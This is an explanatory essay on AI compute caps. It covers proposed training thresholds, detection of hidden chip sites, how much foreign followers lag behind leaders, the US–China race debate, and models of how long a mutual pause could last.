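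Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would limit runs to 10^25 operations. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would allow up to 10^27 but require a licence for any run of 10^25 or more, as would Anthony Aguirre in a separate plan. Miotti and colleagues would also limit processing speed to 10^19 operations a second. At that speed, a developer would need more than three years to reach 10^27, which would give inspectors time to notice a forbidden run.

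The highest of these limits is a thousand times the lowest, which reflects how little anyone knows about how much compute makes a model dangerous. The treaty's drafters would have preferred to limit capability directly, but they concluded that nobody could confidently predict a model's abilities before training.

### Can inspectors find hidden chips?

Inspectors would have to watch the chips they know about, track new chips from the factory and find any that a developer or government had hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think watching known chips is feasible. Inspectors could measure a data centre's power use and network traffic, rerun some of its declared work, and switch the data centre off if doubts remained.

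New chips are also fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the processors' finest patterns.

Hidden chips are the hardest part of enforcing a compute cap. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that.

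Those results are for sites that nobody tried to disguise. The research group Epoch AI identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but it had located sites with only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips could remain unaccounted for after a closer search. They conclude that outsiders couldn't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government was actively hiding it. Intelligence agencies may do better than these public methods.

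A hidden site matters more when the limit is lower. According to the draft treaty, 16 H100s can perform 10^22 operations in about a week. If speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, a hidden site with 10,000 of them could exceed a limit of 10^24 operations in about a day and a limit of 10^25 in 11 days, but it would need about three years to exceed 10^27. A lower limit stops a larger number of dangerous models, but it is much harder to enforce.

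A government can enforce a domestic cap more easily, because it can enter its own companies' buildings and demand their electricity bills. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. But a US cap would be harder to defend against competition from developers it didn't cover.

### Developers outside the rule

A US cap wouldn't bind Chinese companies, startups in other countries, or people abroad who improve an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with enough chips can run it or train it further. The cap would fail if developers outside it used enough compute, just as a whaling agreement, in Schelling's example, fails if ships that haven't joined catch enough whales.

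How long a cap can last depends partly on how far behind the developers outside it are. David Bellamy estimated that his own company's open-source model was about six months behind the leaders, and the AI Futures Project assumes a six-month lag for a foreign follower in its scenario. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and matched the approach. This evidence consists of a company's estimate of its own position, an assumption and a single case, so it gives only a rough idea of the lag.

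A follower that is six months behind may need more than six months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for two countries. On a scale where the whole takeoff is 1, the follower starts about 0.058 behind. At first it gains 0.0062 a month by learning from the leader and 0.0014 from its own research. At that speed it would catch up in less than eight months, but the learning slows, so it takes 12. Gan chose the model's values to match the AI Futures Project's guess of 12 months, so the model offers an explanation for that figure but doesn't confirm it.

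If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Selling chips to a rival therefore shortens how long a country can safely restrain its own developers. The United States has loosened its export controls several times, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Some domestic rules could increase the danger worldwide. Gan found this for a monthly ceiling on risk and for a rule that makes developers wait before using new models in their research. Both reduce the risk from the leader's own systems, but they slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. The AI Futures Project's compute floors spread the delay more evenly.

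A rule that tightens as AI improves could be worse than a constant one when a foreign rival is racing, even if it would be better if every developer had to obey it. Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, much shorter than the nine months in the AI Futures Project's example, so it would expose the United States less.

### Would a domestic cap hand China the lead?

American officials often argue that restraint would help China. Vice President JD Vance warned that if the United States paused for safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of imperfect alignment. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Amodei also thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. Companies make the same argument about each other, but no government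 has the authority to impose a common rule on both countries.

The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner turned this into a safety argument in 2024. He wanted the United States to compete hard because a large lead would let the country spend a few months on alignment at the critical moment without losing first place. His reasoning resembles Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that a lead improves safety only if the leading country uses it for that purpose. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. They add that China might attack before the United States finished building superintelligence, and that an American monopoly on it could help a dictator take power at home. Trying to build the lead could also make China race harder, which would leave less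 of a lead to use for safety.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they cite research that traces the story of a race almost entirely to people and companies linked to the United States. This is only partly reassuring, because a government could keep such a programme secret. They accept that China might start racing if it came to believe the United States was racing.

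Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race, unlike the race to land people on the moon, has no finish line, so a country with the best model this year can lose its lead next year. They also argue that racing is partly self-defeating, because rivals learn from whoever is ahead. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Anthropic says that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own models.

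If Arbel and Tokson are right about followers learning from the leader, a US cap would slow China as well. In Gan's scenario, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader, so it would have less to copy if the leader slowed down. The United States would then lose less of its lead than officials fear. But the follower would continue its own research, and it would eventually overtake a leader that progressed more slowly than that research did.

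The argument that leads don't last is weaker if AI speeds up its own development enough for a lead to grow. Arbel and Tokson doubt this will happen, because returns to research usually diminish and because chips and electricity would still limit progress. They concede that leads in stealth aircraft and chip-making machines have lasted for decades, but they attribute this to manufacturing skills that are harder to copy than software.

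The case against a domestic cap is therefore strongest when the cap is strict and lasts several years while China keeps improving its own research. The case is much weaker against a slowdown of a few months, particularly if the United States also sells China fewer chips and protects its models from copying.

### A limit on both countries

A longer slowdown would need China's agreement. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments planned another exchange by November. A limit on compute would need talks of this kind first, though neither the channel nor the dialogue sets one. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's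 inspectors visit their missile sites, even though their relations were much worse in most respects than those between the United States and China.

Gan modeled how long an agreement to pause could last if both countries kept adding chips, with compute doubling every six months. If the follower broke the agreement at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it broke the agreement after two years, it would need only 5.7 months. As the pause went on, the leader would have less time to discover a breach and respond, so the countries would have to pay for closer monitoring. After about 19 months, the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth.

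Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to about 32 months, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If both countries also did the same amount of verified safety research, the agreement could last about 25 months at the original cost. These figures depend on invented values for what each country has at stake. They also leave out the danger that inspectors would learn military secrets, which has often kept rivals from agreeing to arms control.

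The AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, would have to last much longer than any of these examples. Whether it lasts could depend on the type of cap. If the agreement limited only how developers used their chips, each country's ability to break it quickly would keep growing. If it also stopped both countries from adding chips, a cheating country's research would speed up much less over time, and the leader would keep more of its time to respond. But both countries would have to give up the ordinary services that new chips could provide, which a limit on research alone wouldn't require.
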